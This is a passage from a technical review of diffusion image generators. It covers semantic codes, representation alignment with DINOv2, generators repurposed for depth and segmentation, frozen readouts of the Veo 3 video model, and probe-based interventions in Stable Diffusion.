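If a denoiser has no single variable for meaning, engineers can add one. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) represent each picture with two codes. A semantic code of 512 numbers summarises the content, and a stochastic code, which is the starting noise, holds the rest.

The semantic code comes from an encoder that receives the clean image, z = Enc(x₀). The denoiser takes z as an extra input and uses it to rescale the activations in its layers. Preechakul and colleagues trained both networks together on the ordinary noise-prediction loss:

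L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, z)‖²

This loss falls when z contains information that is missing from the noisy image, so training pushes the encoder to include whatever helps most. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, and 512 numbers leave room only for a summary. Editing a photograph then takes four steps:

1. Pass the photograph through the encoder to get z.
2. Invert the photograph, with z as an extra input, to get the starting noise.
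3. Move z along the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates, for example, the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces.
4. Denoise from the same starting noise with the new z.

Shen and colleagues had edited GAN images in much the same way, but here the encoder computes a real photograph's code directly. Linear classifiers applied to these codes scored an AUROC of 0.925 across 40 facial attributes, compared with 0.891 for codes recovered from StyleGAN, a leading GAN. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

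Most of the content seems to be in the semantic code. When Preechakul and colleagues kept that code and drew new random noise, only details such as hair and skin changed. The LPIPS distance from the original photograph was 0.073 with random noise, 0.011 with the recovered noise, and 0.063 for an ordinary diffusion model using inversion. Blending the semantic codes and recovered noise of two photographs produced a smooth transition between the faces, but blending inverted noise from the ordinary model did not. That inverted noise may retain a faint linear trace of the original pixels.

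These results only partly support the claim that semantic structure has to be supplied from outside. The encoder had no labels or pretrained network to learn from, so the denoising loss was enough to produce a semantic code once the system had a small variable to hold it. At least for faces, the ordinary denoiser may be limited mainly by its architecture rather than its loss.

The extra code also has drawbacks. To generate new pictures, Preechakul and colleagues had to train a second diffusion model that produces semantic codes. With 100 sampling steps, the combined system improved the FID for faces from 12.03 to 10.59 but worsened it for horses from 5.97 to 6.71. The code has no spatial layout, so it is a poor fit for tasks that depend on where things are. Photographs unlike the training data can also get codes that don't support blending or interpretation.

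*Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single code with five, taken from different levels of the encoder and fed to the matching levels of the denoiser. With random starting noise, this reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.073 to 0.038. Enlarging the single code to the same total of 2,560 numbers gave worse reconstructions than using five codes, so the levels themselves helped. Lu, Wu and colleagues also made edits more specific by setting all but the largest weights in a classifier's direction to zero. This let them age a face without adding glasses, and human judges chose their method over three alternatives in 76.2 percent of comparisons.

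### Representation alignment

Another approach is to borrow semantic structure from an encoder that already has it. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, first measured how much of this structure a denoiser learns unaided. They used SiT, a flow-matching version of Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer, trained for 7 million iterations on ImageNet. Linear probes predicted the object class best at layer 20 of 28, but their accuracy there was still well below DINOv2's, and it declined quickly in later layers.

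They also measured how often two networks place the same images close together. By this measure, SiT was closer to DINOv2 than a masked autoencoder was, but not as close as MoCo v3, another self-supervised encoder. SiT's similarity to DINOv2 increased slowly with model size and training time.

Their method, REPA, adds a term to the training loss. DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a vector y[n] for each patch n. The denoiser processes the noisy version, and a small network p converts its activations h[n] at the same patch into a vector of the same length. The added term is

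L_REPA = −E [ (1/N) Σₙ cos(y[n], p(h[n])) ]

and the total loss is the usual denoising loss plus 0.5 · L_REPA. In effect, the denoiser has to predict from a noisy image what DINOv2 would compute from the clean one. Generation then needs neither DINOv2 nor p.

Yu and colleagues settled on aligning layer 8. They tried several depths in a SiT with 24 layers, training each version for 400,000 iterations:

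| Aligned layer | Probe accuracy at that layer | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

Beyond layer 8, probe accuracy continued to improve while the images got worse, so making a denoiser's semantics more readable doesn't necessarily improve its images. Yu and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers need to be reserved for fine detail.

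REPA made training much faster. The largest SiT reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million iterations without REPA and 7.9 after 400,000 with it, a 17.5-fold speed-up. After 4 million iterations with REPA, its FID was 5.9. The gap was smaller with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the class label during sampling. In that setting, REPA improved the final FID from 2.06 to 1.80. The best published score with REPA, 1.42, also used a guidance schedule that the SiT without REPA did not have. FID compares images using a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so it may be especially sensitive to the features that a pretrained encoder supplies.

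### Generating in an encoder's own space

REPA still uses a conventional VAE latent. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of alignment from methods that build semantics into the latent space itself. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) introduced one such method, the representation autoencoder (RAE), which replaces the VAE's encoder with a frozen one such as DINOv2.

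A decoder first learns to turn the frozen encoder's output back into pixels. According to *RAE-AR* (2026), which follows the same recipe, the decoder minimises a mixture of pixel error, LPIPS distance and an adversarial loss. A diffusion transformer then learns to generate the encoder's output from noise. For a 256 × 256 image, this output has 256 tokens. The base version of DINOv2 gives each token 768 numbers, so the output contains 196,608 values, as many as the original RGB image.

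Many researchers had assumed such a space was too large and too abstract for generating images. To make it work, the RAE team matched the transformer's width to the token size, shifted the noise schedule to suit the extra dimensions, and trained the decoder on slightly noisy tokens so it could tolerate imperfect ones. The resulting model had an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. The unguided score is far better than REPA's 5.9, although the two denoisers also differ in design.

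*RPiAE* (2026) finds that a frozen encoder limits how accurately the decoder can reproduce a photograph, and that the resulting reconstruction errors accumulate when someone edits it. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that combining the encoder's last few layers recovers more low-level detail. It also finds that RAE and REPA complement each other, and that the improved system converges ten times faster than the original RAE.

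A "smile" direction found in a denoiser that takes DINOv2's output as input could have come from that input. The same is true of a denoiser that uses the semantic autoencoder from FLUX.2.

### Why alignment helps

Yu and colleagues found that encoders with better probe accuracy made better targets for REPA, and concluded that the denoiser benefits from semantically meaningful features. In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this on 27 encoders and found only a weak correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the resulting FID (0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1).

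Spatial structure was a much better predictor. One measure of it is the average similarity between nearby patches minus the average similarity between distant ones. This and three similar measures had correlations of about 0.85 to 0.89 with FID. The encoder of SAM2, a segmentation model, was a better target than PE-Core-G, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 24.1 percent and PE-Core-G's is 82.8 percent. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges that predate deep learning, gave some improvement.

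Singh and colleagues also changed the target directly. DINOv2 produces one additional vector that summarises the whole image, and they added increasing amounts of it to every patch. Probe accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 percent, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because adding the same vector everywhere also makes the patches more alike. It shows that losing the differences between patches is harmful, but not whether global information would help if those differences were preserved.

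The improved method, iREPA, makes the opposite change. It subtracts part of the average from every patch, rescales what remains, and replaces p with a convolution that preserves spatial relationships. At 100,000 iterations, iREPA lowered FID from 32.35 to 18.19 with PE-Core-G as the target and from 19.06 to 16.96 with DINOv2. By 400,000 iterations, the improvement with DINOv2 was only from 7.76 to 7.52, so for an encoder that was already a good target, iREPA mostly sped up early training.

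Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, separate global and local information more cleanly. They scale each patch vector to length 1 and write it as ȳ + ỹ[n], where ȳ is the average over the image and ỹ[n] is the patch's difference from that average. If they split the denoiser's projected activations in the same way, the similarity that REPA maximises becomes

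ȳ · h̄ + (1/N) Σₙ ỹ[n] · h̃[n]

with no cross terms, because the differences sum to zero. They could therefore train on either part alone. REPA's improvement in FID came mainly from the differences between patches, which agrees with Singh and colleagues.

But global information was very useful as an input. Ji and colleagues gave the denoiser the image's average vector as an extra token and kept the REPA loss unchanged. After 400,000 iterations, FID improved from 24.4 to 9.3 in a small SiT and from 10.0 to 3.5 in a larger one. With the token and REPA together, probe scores for the differences between patches rose by 3.4 times the sum of the gains from each alone, even though the token contains no information about those differences.

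Their explanation is that a very noisy image reveals little about its overall content. At the highest noise level, REPA alone matched the average vector no better than the class label would, and the denoiser already has that label. An extra loss therefore cannot recover much of the missing information, which has to be supplied as an extra input. When generating a new picture, there is no photograph from which to compute the average vector, so a small, separately trained model samples an average vector for the requested class. The small model thus partly determines what the picture will show, and the denoiser renders it.

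This largely reconciles the two positions. Singh and colleagues are probably right about what makes a good training target, but their results do not imply that global meaning is unimportant for generating images.

### Feeding the representation back

*Representation-Augmented Diffusions* (RAD; Mandt, 2026) also gives the denoiser a semantic input, but starts from a probabilistic model that treats the semantic representation as a latent variable alongside the noisy image. Mandt derives a lower bound on the data likelihood under this model and shows that existing alignment methods are special cases of it. Those methods train the denoiser to produce a good representation but make no further explicit use of it. RAD feeds the aligned representation back into the denoiser.

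Without guidance, RAD matched the FID of the fully trained SiT on ImageNet after about 100,000 training iterations, compared with 7 million for SiT. It also needed fewer sampling steps for a given image quality, worked for text-to-image generation, and kept features that are useful for telling images apart. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* proposes a similar loop in which the denoiser receives its own predicted representation at each step. Its aim is to keep the representation available during generation, when the pretrained encoder is absent.

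Ji and colleagues report the same factor of 70. Since REPA needed 17.5 times fewer iterations than SiT, the newer methods need roughly a quarter as many iterations as REPA. Iteration counts also leave out the compute used to train the pretrained encoder, so the saving is smaller for anyone who would have to train one.

These results are the strongest evidence from aligned models that an explicit semantic variable helps a denoiser. REPA could have worked just by providing a better training signal, but if the denoiser also improves when it receives the representation as an input, it must be using that information to generate the image.

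### Whether alignment only saves time

These speed-ups don't rule out that denoisers learn semantic structure by themselves. SiT's agreement with DINOv2 was already growing during ordinary training, so REPA may only shorten a slow phase of that learning.

Some later work fits this reading. Xu and colleagues describe HASTE, a method that switches alignment off partway through training because its benefit doesn't last. HASTE's developers compared the directions in which the denoising and alignment losses push the weights. Alignment helped for roughly the first 200,000 iterations and had little effect over the next 200,000. After that, it could erase fine details, which the pretrained encoder doesn't represent well.

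An outside encoder may not be necessary either. *Representation Alignment for Diffusion Transformers Without External Components* (Jiang, 2026) aligns a denoiser with its own representations and reports performance comparable to methods that use a pretrained encoder. *Hierarchical Diffusion Transformer for End-to-End Image Generation* (Wu, 2026) instead changes the architecture and works directly on pixels. Its transformer gathers related tokens into groups, processes one token per group, then restores the original layout. The model learned to group objects and their parts without segmentation labels and reached an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet.

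Both results count against the claim that semantic structure has to come from another network. But they don't show that plain denoising is enough, because Jiang added a training objective and Wu's design pushed the model to summarise. Preechakul and colleagues' encoder supports the same conclusions, since it also learned from the images alone but needed a dedicated place for its code.

In the training runs that Yu and colleagues compared, alignment improved the result as well as speeding up training: REPA's FID was 5.9 after 4 million iterations, well below the 8.3 that SiT reached without alignment after 7 million. A much longer run might let the plain denoiser catch up, but they describe its progress towards DINOv2 as slow and insufficient.

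An aligned model is still not good evidence about an unaided one, because after a denoiser has learned to imitate DINOv2, a high probe score partly reflects DINOv2's abilities. The most relevant measurement is the one Yu and colleagues made before adding REPA, which mainly tests recognition of ImageNet classes. A denoiser could do poorly on that test and still have a direction in its latent space that reliably controls smiles.

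Faster training also does not show that alignment makes a model easier to edit. Yu, Singh and their colleagues mainly measured image quality and what probes could decode, and did not test whether one shift has the same effect on many images. A direct test would be to train the same denoiser with and without alignment until image quality matched, then search both models for editing directions.

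## The case that learning to generate images teaches general vision

Researchers who align denoisers with DINOv2 mainly want better pictures, while a third group is more interested in what else a trained generator can do. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to generate images prepares a model for vision tasks in the same way that learning to predict text prepares a language model for language tasks. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A much shorter second stage, called instruction tuning, then teaches it to answer questions or summarise documents. Gabeur, Long and colleagues argue that light tuning is likewise enough to bring out what an image generator has already learned.

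If learning to generate images teaches general vision, a generator should need few labelled examples to learn a vision task, and a better-trained generator should perform better after the same tuning. Researchers have been testing both predictions since 2023, starting with Stable Diffusion.

### The denoiser as a backbone

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Visual Perception*, built a system called VPD. It uses Stable Diffusion's U-Net as a backbone, the part of a vision system that turns a picture into features for a smaller network, the task head. To label every pixel in a photograph, VPD works as follows:

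1. Encode the photograph as a VAE latent, add no noise, and pass it through the U-Net once.
2. Put the name of each possible class into the prompt "a photo of a ...", and adjust the resulting text vectors with a small adapter.
3. Collect the U-Net's features at four resolutions.
4. Attach the cross-attention maps, which indicate where each class name matches the picture.
5. Pass everything to the task head, which predicts the labels.

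VPD freezes the VAE encoder and text encoder but trains the U-Net at a tenth of the base learning rate, so it doesn't test frozen U-Net features.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the pretrained denoiser in VPD mostly helped early in training. They measured segmentation on ADE20K, a varied set of labelled photographs, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). This divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area that either covers, then averages over classes. After 4,000 iterations, VPD scored 43.9 percent, ConvNeXt-XL, a network pretrained on labelled images, scored 43.2, and a masked autoencoder scored 37.8. After full training, VPD scored 53.7 percent and the other two both scored 53.6. On a task where the system must find an object from a description, VPD led the previous best method by 10.5 points after one pass through the data, but by only 0.5 points after full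 training.

The prompts contributed fairly little. VPD scored 46.9 percent after 8,000 iterations with an empty prompt and 48.7 percent with the class names, adapter and attention maps. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues got better segmentation and depth estimates by using automatically generated captions (*Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception*, 2023). However, a captioning system has already recognised much of what is in a picture, so some of the improvement may come from the captions' content.

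The most useful test of whether pretraining helps compared successive releases of Stable Diffusion 1, which share an architecture but differ in how long they trained. VPD's score after 8,000 iterations was more than 4 points higher with version 1.5 than with version 1.1. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from pretraining and not just from the size of the network. But Stable Diffusion trains on captioned pictures, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that longer training helped mainly by improving the match between pictures and words. A generator trained without captions might improve less.

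### Depth as a picture

VPD needs a task head because a denoiser normally outputs pictures, not labels or distances. Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for one in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*. Their model, Marigold, takes a photograph and generates a grey image in which brightness represents distance.

A single photograph often doesn't reveal absolute scale, since a doll's house can look like a real one. Marigold therefore predicts depth only up to an unknown scale and shift. For each training image, Ke and colleagues rescale the depth d to

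d̃ = 2 · [(d − d₂)/(d₉₈ − d₂) − ½]

where d₂ and d₉₈ are the 2nd and 98th percentiles of depth in that image. If these are 2 and 10 metres, a point 4 metres away gets a value of −0.5, and most points fall between −1 and 1, the range the VAE expects.

The VAE stays frozen and encodes both the photograph and the depth image. The U-Net receives the clean photograph code and a noisy depth code, and learns to remove the noise from the depth code. This doubles its input channels, so Ke and colleagues duplicate the first layer's weights and halve them, which keeps the activations at about their usual size. They turn off text conditioning and tune only the U-Net, with the ordinary denoising loss.

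Training Marigold took two and a half days on one consumer graphics card and used 74,000 computer-generated images. Ke and colleagues then tested it on five sets of real scenes, fitting the best scale and shift to each depth prediction before measuring its average relative error. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, Marigold's error was 5.5 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for Omnidata, an earlier model trained on about 12 million images. But on DIODE, which mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, Marigold's error was 30.8 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the best earlier model.

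The choice of tuning data mattered more than the pretraining claim might suggest. In a separate comparison, Marigold's error on indoor scenes was 13.9 percent when it was tuned only on synthetic streets and 5.7 percent when it was tuned only on a more varied set of synthetic interiors. Tuning on the interiors also gave a lower error on real streets, 13.7 percent against 15.4. If tuning taught only the output format, either set should have been enough, so some of Marigold's skill must come from the tuning images, or at least depend on them.

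### Depth in a single step

Marigold originally used 50 denoising steps and combined ten runs, for a total of 500 passes through the U-Net. In *Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think*, Martin Garcia, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2024) traced Marigold's apparent need for so many steps to a bug. When sampling in a single step, the software gave the U-Net pure noise but the timestep for an almost clean image, so the U-Net returned the noise nearly unchanged. With the correct timestep, one step worked about as well as the full procedure and was more than 200 times faster.

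It makes sense that one step is enough, because a photograph usually has only one plausible depth map. A picture estimated from pure noise in one step is blurred because many pictures fit the same prompt.

Martin Garcia and colleagues then removed the noise altogether. They fixed the timestep at its maximum, replaced the noise with zeros, and trained the U-Net directly on the error in the decoded depth map. The clean-sample estimate for a model that predicts velocity v̂ is

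ẑ₀ = √α · z − √(1 − α) · v̂

and α is almost zero at the last timestep, so the depth code is simply −v̂. This turns the generator into an ordinary network that maps a photograph to depth. It outperformed Marigold, even when they started from Stable Diffusion and skipped Marigold's training entirely. The benefit therefore comes from the pretrained weights, and generating the depth map by gradual denoising adds little.

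*Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the method, starts from Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion transformer for editing pictures. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and uses W + BA, where B and A are thin trainable matrices. B has 128 columns, so a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix would need 768,000 trainable numbers instead of 9 million. The network f makes one pass at a fixed timestep, and the depth code is z(photo) − f(z(photo)). A second stage also tunes the VAE decoder to sharpen object edges.

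Depth Anything V2 is a useful comparison because it starts from DINOv2 instead of a generator. The table gives average relative errors in percent, as reported by Pavlovic and colleagues:

| Model | Starting point | Depth training images | NYUv2 | KITTI | ETH3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | Stable Diffusion 2 | 74,000 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Depth Anything V2, small training set | DINOv2 | 54,000 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
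| Depth Anything V2, full training set | DINOv2 | 62.6 million | 4.5 | 7.4 | 13.1 |
| Marigold V2 | Qwen-Image-Edit | 74,000 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

When trained on similar amounts of depth data, the original Marigold and Depth Anything V2 were about equal on NYUv2, and each did better on one of the other two tests. Marigold V2 beat both on all three tests, and also beat the version of Depth Anything V2 trained on over 800 times as many depth images. Pavlovic and colleagues took the older models' results from another paper, so small differences may not mean much. Specialised models with large training sets remain competitive. For example, π³ was trained on more than 9 million images and has an error of 2.9 percent on NYUv2.

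Pavlovic and colleagues also trained the denoiser to match features that DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, computes from the true depth map. After 160,000 steps, the errors were nearly the same with and without this extra training (3.68 and 3.62 percent on NYUv2), which suggests that it doesn't weaken the case for generative pretraining. When they applied the same training recipe to three generators, the average error was 7.1 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.8 for FLUX.2 klein and 4.1 for Qwen-Image-Edit. This fits the prediction that better generators make better vision models, though the three also differ in architecture and training data.

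### From depth to segmentation

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model as a Generalist Segmentation Learner*, applied Marigold's approach to segmentation. To train their system, DiGSeg, they encoded each segmentation map with the frozen VAE and tuned the U-Net to generate that encoding from noise, given the photograph. Unlike Marigold, DiGSeg keeps the text input, with CLIP's text encoder frozen, so users can name classes that were not in the tuning data.

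After tuning on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs, DiGSeg scored 43.2 percent on ADE20K's 150 classes, compared with 41.8 for the best alternative listed. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it scored 38.5 percent, compared with 37.9. Seg4Diff also builds on Stable Diffusion and uses the same tuning data, but it relies on the model's internal attention maps or features. It scored 35.2 percent on ADE20K and 26.0 on Cityscapes. Wang and colleagues say that tuning the denoiser worked better than using it as a feature extractor. These scores are consistent with that, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

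### Vision Banana

Marigold and DiGSeg each turn an image generator into a specialized model. Gabeur and colleagues wanted one model that could handle many vision tasks and still generate images. They created Vision Banana by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original data with a small proportion of vision tasks mixed in. In human comparisons with the original model, Vision Banana won 53.5 percent of the time for generating images and 47.8 percent for editing them, so it kept its original abilities.

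Every answer is a colour-coded image. For segmentation, the prompt might ask for cats in red and the background in yellow, and a short program then assigns each pixel to the nearest listed colour. When the task is to separate individual objects, such as several dogs, nobody knows in advance how many colours are needed, so the model picks a different colour for each dog and a clustering program extracts the masks.

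Depth needs a code that can be converted back to metres. Gabeur and colleagues first compress the distance d. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

for d in metres, so 1 metre becomes 0.17, 10 metres becomes 0.75, and an infinite distance would be 1. They then use f as a position on a path along the edges of the cube of possible red, green and blue values, from black to white. To decode a pixel, they find the nearest point on the path and calculate

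d = 10 · [(1 − f)^(−1/2) − 1]

Nearby distances get most of the colour range. An error of +0.01 in f turns 10 metres into 10.4 but 50 metres into 65.

Gabeur and colleagues excluded each benchmark's training data from the tuning mixture. The segmentation scores below use slightly different measures of overlap, but higher is always better.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best other model not trained on the benchmark | Best model trained on it |
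|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| RefCOCOg (objects described in words) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 |
| ReasonSeg (descriptions that need reasoning) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 |
| SA-Co/Gold (individual objects) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 |

Vision Banana's 4.7-point lead over SAM 3 on Cityscapes is impressive because SAM 3 is a specialised segmentation model. Vision Banana is still 14.3 points behind SegMan-L, which was trained on Cityscapes.

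For depth, Gabeur and colleagues measured the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Across four datasets, Vision Banana averaged 0.929 and Depth Anything 3 averaged 0.918. Vision Banana used no information about the camera's lens and no real depth measurements. Depth Anything 3 was still better on NYUv2 and KITTI, while Vision Banana was better on ETH3D and especially on DIODE's indoor scenes (0.917 to 0.838).

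The average also leaves out nuScenes, a driving dataset on which Vision Banana scored 0.643, compared with 0.840 for UniK3D. The colour code's low precision at long range may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because Vision Banana scored 0.915 on KITTI, which also consists of street scenes.

### How much image generation explains

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that tuning only made them usable. This is compatible with their results, but several other things could have contributed to them.

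On two benchmarks, Vision Banana relies on a separate language model. For ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turns each difficult query into a plain description, which is then passed to Vision Banana. SAM 3 also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the score doesn't measure Vision Banana's own reasoning. On SA-Co/Gold, many queries name objects that are not in the picture, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filters these out. The final score is roughly mask quality multiplied by filtering accuracy. For mask quality alone, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and an earlier model, DINO-X, scored 55.2. With an equally good filter, DINO-X would have a final score of about 46, so nearly all of Vision Banana's lead over it comes from Gemini's filtering. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models would also benefit from such a filter.

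The tuning data are private, and Gabeur and colleagues describe them as a "small amount" without giving a number. In-house models labelled the ordinary photographs, so Vision Banana may have learned some of its segmentation skill from those models, just as an aligned denoiser learns from DINOv2. The depth data came from rendering engines, so this objection doesn't apply to depth.

It's also unclear whether Vision Banana is evidence about diffusion. Gabeur and colleagues don't describe Nano Banana Pro's architecture or say that it is a diffusion model. They also don't say how much of its ability comes from training on text. Vision Banana can follow colour codes written as structured data, find a chef's name in Chinese and English on a menu, and recognise a toaster standing in for a game controller. A network could learn much of this from language. The most direct way to separate the effects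 of text training and image-generation training would be to take a similar network that was never trained to generate images and tune it on the same vision data, but they report no such experiment. The older comparison of Stable Diffusion releases is more informative on this question because only the amount of pretraining changed.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that a generator's weights are a good starting point for tuning. Tuning changes the activations, so it may gather information that was scattered across the network or build features that the original model never computed. Marigold's success therefore does not imply that Stable Diffusion contains a "depth" direction that someone could use to move a wall further away. Kwon and colleagues' claim about a semantic latent space concerns the activations of an unmodified model, so results from tuned models can't confirm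 or refute it.

### Reading a video model without tuning it

Some methods change the generator less. *Gen4P* (2026), which recovers the geometry of moving scenes, adds small trainable matrices to the video generator Wan2.1, much as Marigold V2 does for images. It passes a noise-free video through the model once and gives the last block's activations to a separate decoder. The original weights stay fixed, but the added matrices change the activations.

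King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026), in *Gen4U*, left the generator unchanged. They used Veo 3, a Google video model. Other researchers had already found that it could attempt some vision tasks from a prompt alone. To analyse a video, they encoded it, added a fixed amount of noise, and ran Veo 3 once with an uninformative prompt such as "A video of a scene". They took the activations from one block, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and trained a small readout on them for each task. The readout for recognising actions has about 6 million parameters.

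| Task and dataset | Measure | Frozen Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions, Something-Something V2 | Accuracy (higher is better) | 72.6% | 72.2% (V-JEPA-H) |
| Depth, ScanNet | Relative error (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.084 (4DS) |
| Camera movement, ScanNet | Endpoint error (lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.08 (DINOv2) |
| Captions, Something-Something V2 | CIDEr (higher is better) | 289.5 | 204.5 (SigLIP) |
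| Captions, COCO photographs | CIDEr (higher is better) | 102.0 | 118.5 (SigLIP) |
| Captions, VATEX videos | CIDEr (higher is better) | 56.7 | 66.0 (SigLIP) |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. Veo 3 did much better than SigLIP on Something-Something V2 but worse on the other two caption sets, perhaps because SigLIP processes frames separately. Movement matters a great deal in Something-Something V2, where a model must distinguish actions such as pouring something and only pretending to pour it. SigLIP also learned by matching pictures to text, so captioning suits it. On COCO, Veo 3 scored 69.3 at the normal input resolution. King and colleagues needed a higher resolution to reach 102.0 because the captions often mention small objects.

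Veo 3's lead in action recognition is small and depends on randomly hiding parts of the activations during training. Without this and similar measures, it scored 71.3 percent, just below V-JEPA-H. King and colleagues don't give Veo 3's size, while V-JEPA-H has only 635 million parameters. Veo 3's lead over V-WALT, an older video diffusion model that scored 59.7 percent with the same kind of readout, is more striking. Earlier studies had concluded from such models that diffusion features capture geometry well but not meaning, which now looks too general.

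King and colleagues also tested the activations without training a readout. They took 1,024 captioned videos and found each video's ten nearest neighbours, once using Veo 3's activations and once using a language model's representation of the captions. The agreement between the two is

A = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(video) ∩ Nᵢ(caption)| / 10

where N is the number of videos and Nᵢ is the set of neighbours of video i. A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same, and random neighbours would give about 0.01. Veo 3 agreed with the captions more than Wan 2.2, an open video generator, or V-WALT did, even though it did not receive the captions. So its activations already group videos partly by meaning, before any tuning or readout. Veo 3 did train on videos paired with text, however, so this doesn't show that learning to generate video would produce the same grouping without language.

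Because the generator was frozen, tuning can't have created the features, which makes these results more relevant to the latent-space question than Vision Banana's. But a readout can combine activations from many positions, and King and colleagues did not test whether changing those activations would change the generated video. Outside researchers also can't yet reproduce the main scores, because Veo 3 is proprietary and only the analysis of its internal structure was repeated on Wan 2.2.

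## Whether the internal directions cause what appears in the image

A property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting the network's output. Suppose the activations h contain a direction w that tracks depth, and the next layer multiplies h by a matrix V. If Vw = 0, a linear probe can still measure depth along w, but the layer does not pass that signal on. Elazar and colleagues found a gap in BERT between the properties a probe can read and those that affect the output. King and colleagues' readouts from Veo 3 do not establish whether the properties they measure affect its output.

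Edits in h-space change the picture, but this is limited evidence because Kwon and colleagues chose the shifts for that effect. A stricter test is to find a direction only by reading activations, then move the activations along it and check whether the picture changes to match.

### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth data. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each, then labelled the finished images with two existing models: TRACER to mark the most prominent object and MiDaS to estimate relative depth. After discarding unsuitable images, they used 246 to train probes and 371 to test them.

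A separate linear probe was trained for each self-attention layer and step to predict the finished image's object mask or depth map from the activations during generation. The Dice score for masks is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the predicted and labelled regions, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Activations | Object mask, step 5 (Dice, higher is better) | Object mask, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 (lower is better) | Depth error, step 15 |
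|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE, given the same partly denoised code | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser (best layer) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

A third of the way through sampling, the probes could locate the main object almost as well as at the end. They did much worse on the untrained network, so the large number of activations alone doesn't explain their accuracy. The VAE's poor scores at step 5 suggest that the denoiser computes the layout rather than copying it from its input.

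At step 2, the probe already outlined the object, but TRACER could not detect it in the decoded pictures, and MiDaS failed on them until step 11. This comparison may exaggerate how much earlier this information appears in the activations than in the picture, because Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy code. The denoiser's clean-sample estimate at the same step would be blurred but much less noisy, and even a blurred picture can show where an object is.

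To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the object while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed:

1. Shift the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in an image 512 pixels wide.
2. At each of the first five steps, pause at the self-attention layers in the U-Net's second half.
3. Adjust the activations by gradient descent until the frozen probe predicts the shifted mask.
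4. Resume sampling, then run TRACER on the finished picture.

Because the probe is linear, its gradient at every position lies along the same vector, the difference between the "object" and "background" weights. Only the gradient's size and sign vary across the image. The optimiser rescales each coordinate, so the actual changes can differ from this vector, but the experiment is still close to a test of a single direction.

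Over 1,855 attempts, the new pictures' masks matched the requested masks with a median Dice score of 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same requested masks, because a large object moved slightly still overlaps its old position. A similar intervention on depth, at all self-attention layers for the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Both edits closed roughly 40 percent of the gap to a perfect match.

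This is good evidence that the denoiser uses the layout information that the probes read. Chen and colleagues compared their edits with unedited pictures, not with random changes of equal size, but a random change is unlikely to move an object to a requested place. Changing the activations later in sampling did not effectively move the object.

In a few hand-made examples, copying an object's depth map to a new position made a second object appear there. Making the second object more distant in the activations made it blurrier or smaller in the picture. But the distant object was already smaller in the requested depth map, so its smaller size in the picture does not show that the model computed the perspective itself.

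### Training a sparse autoencoder on a denoiser

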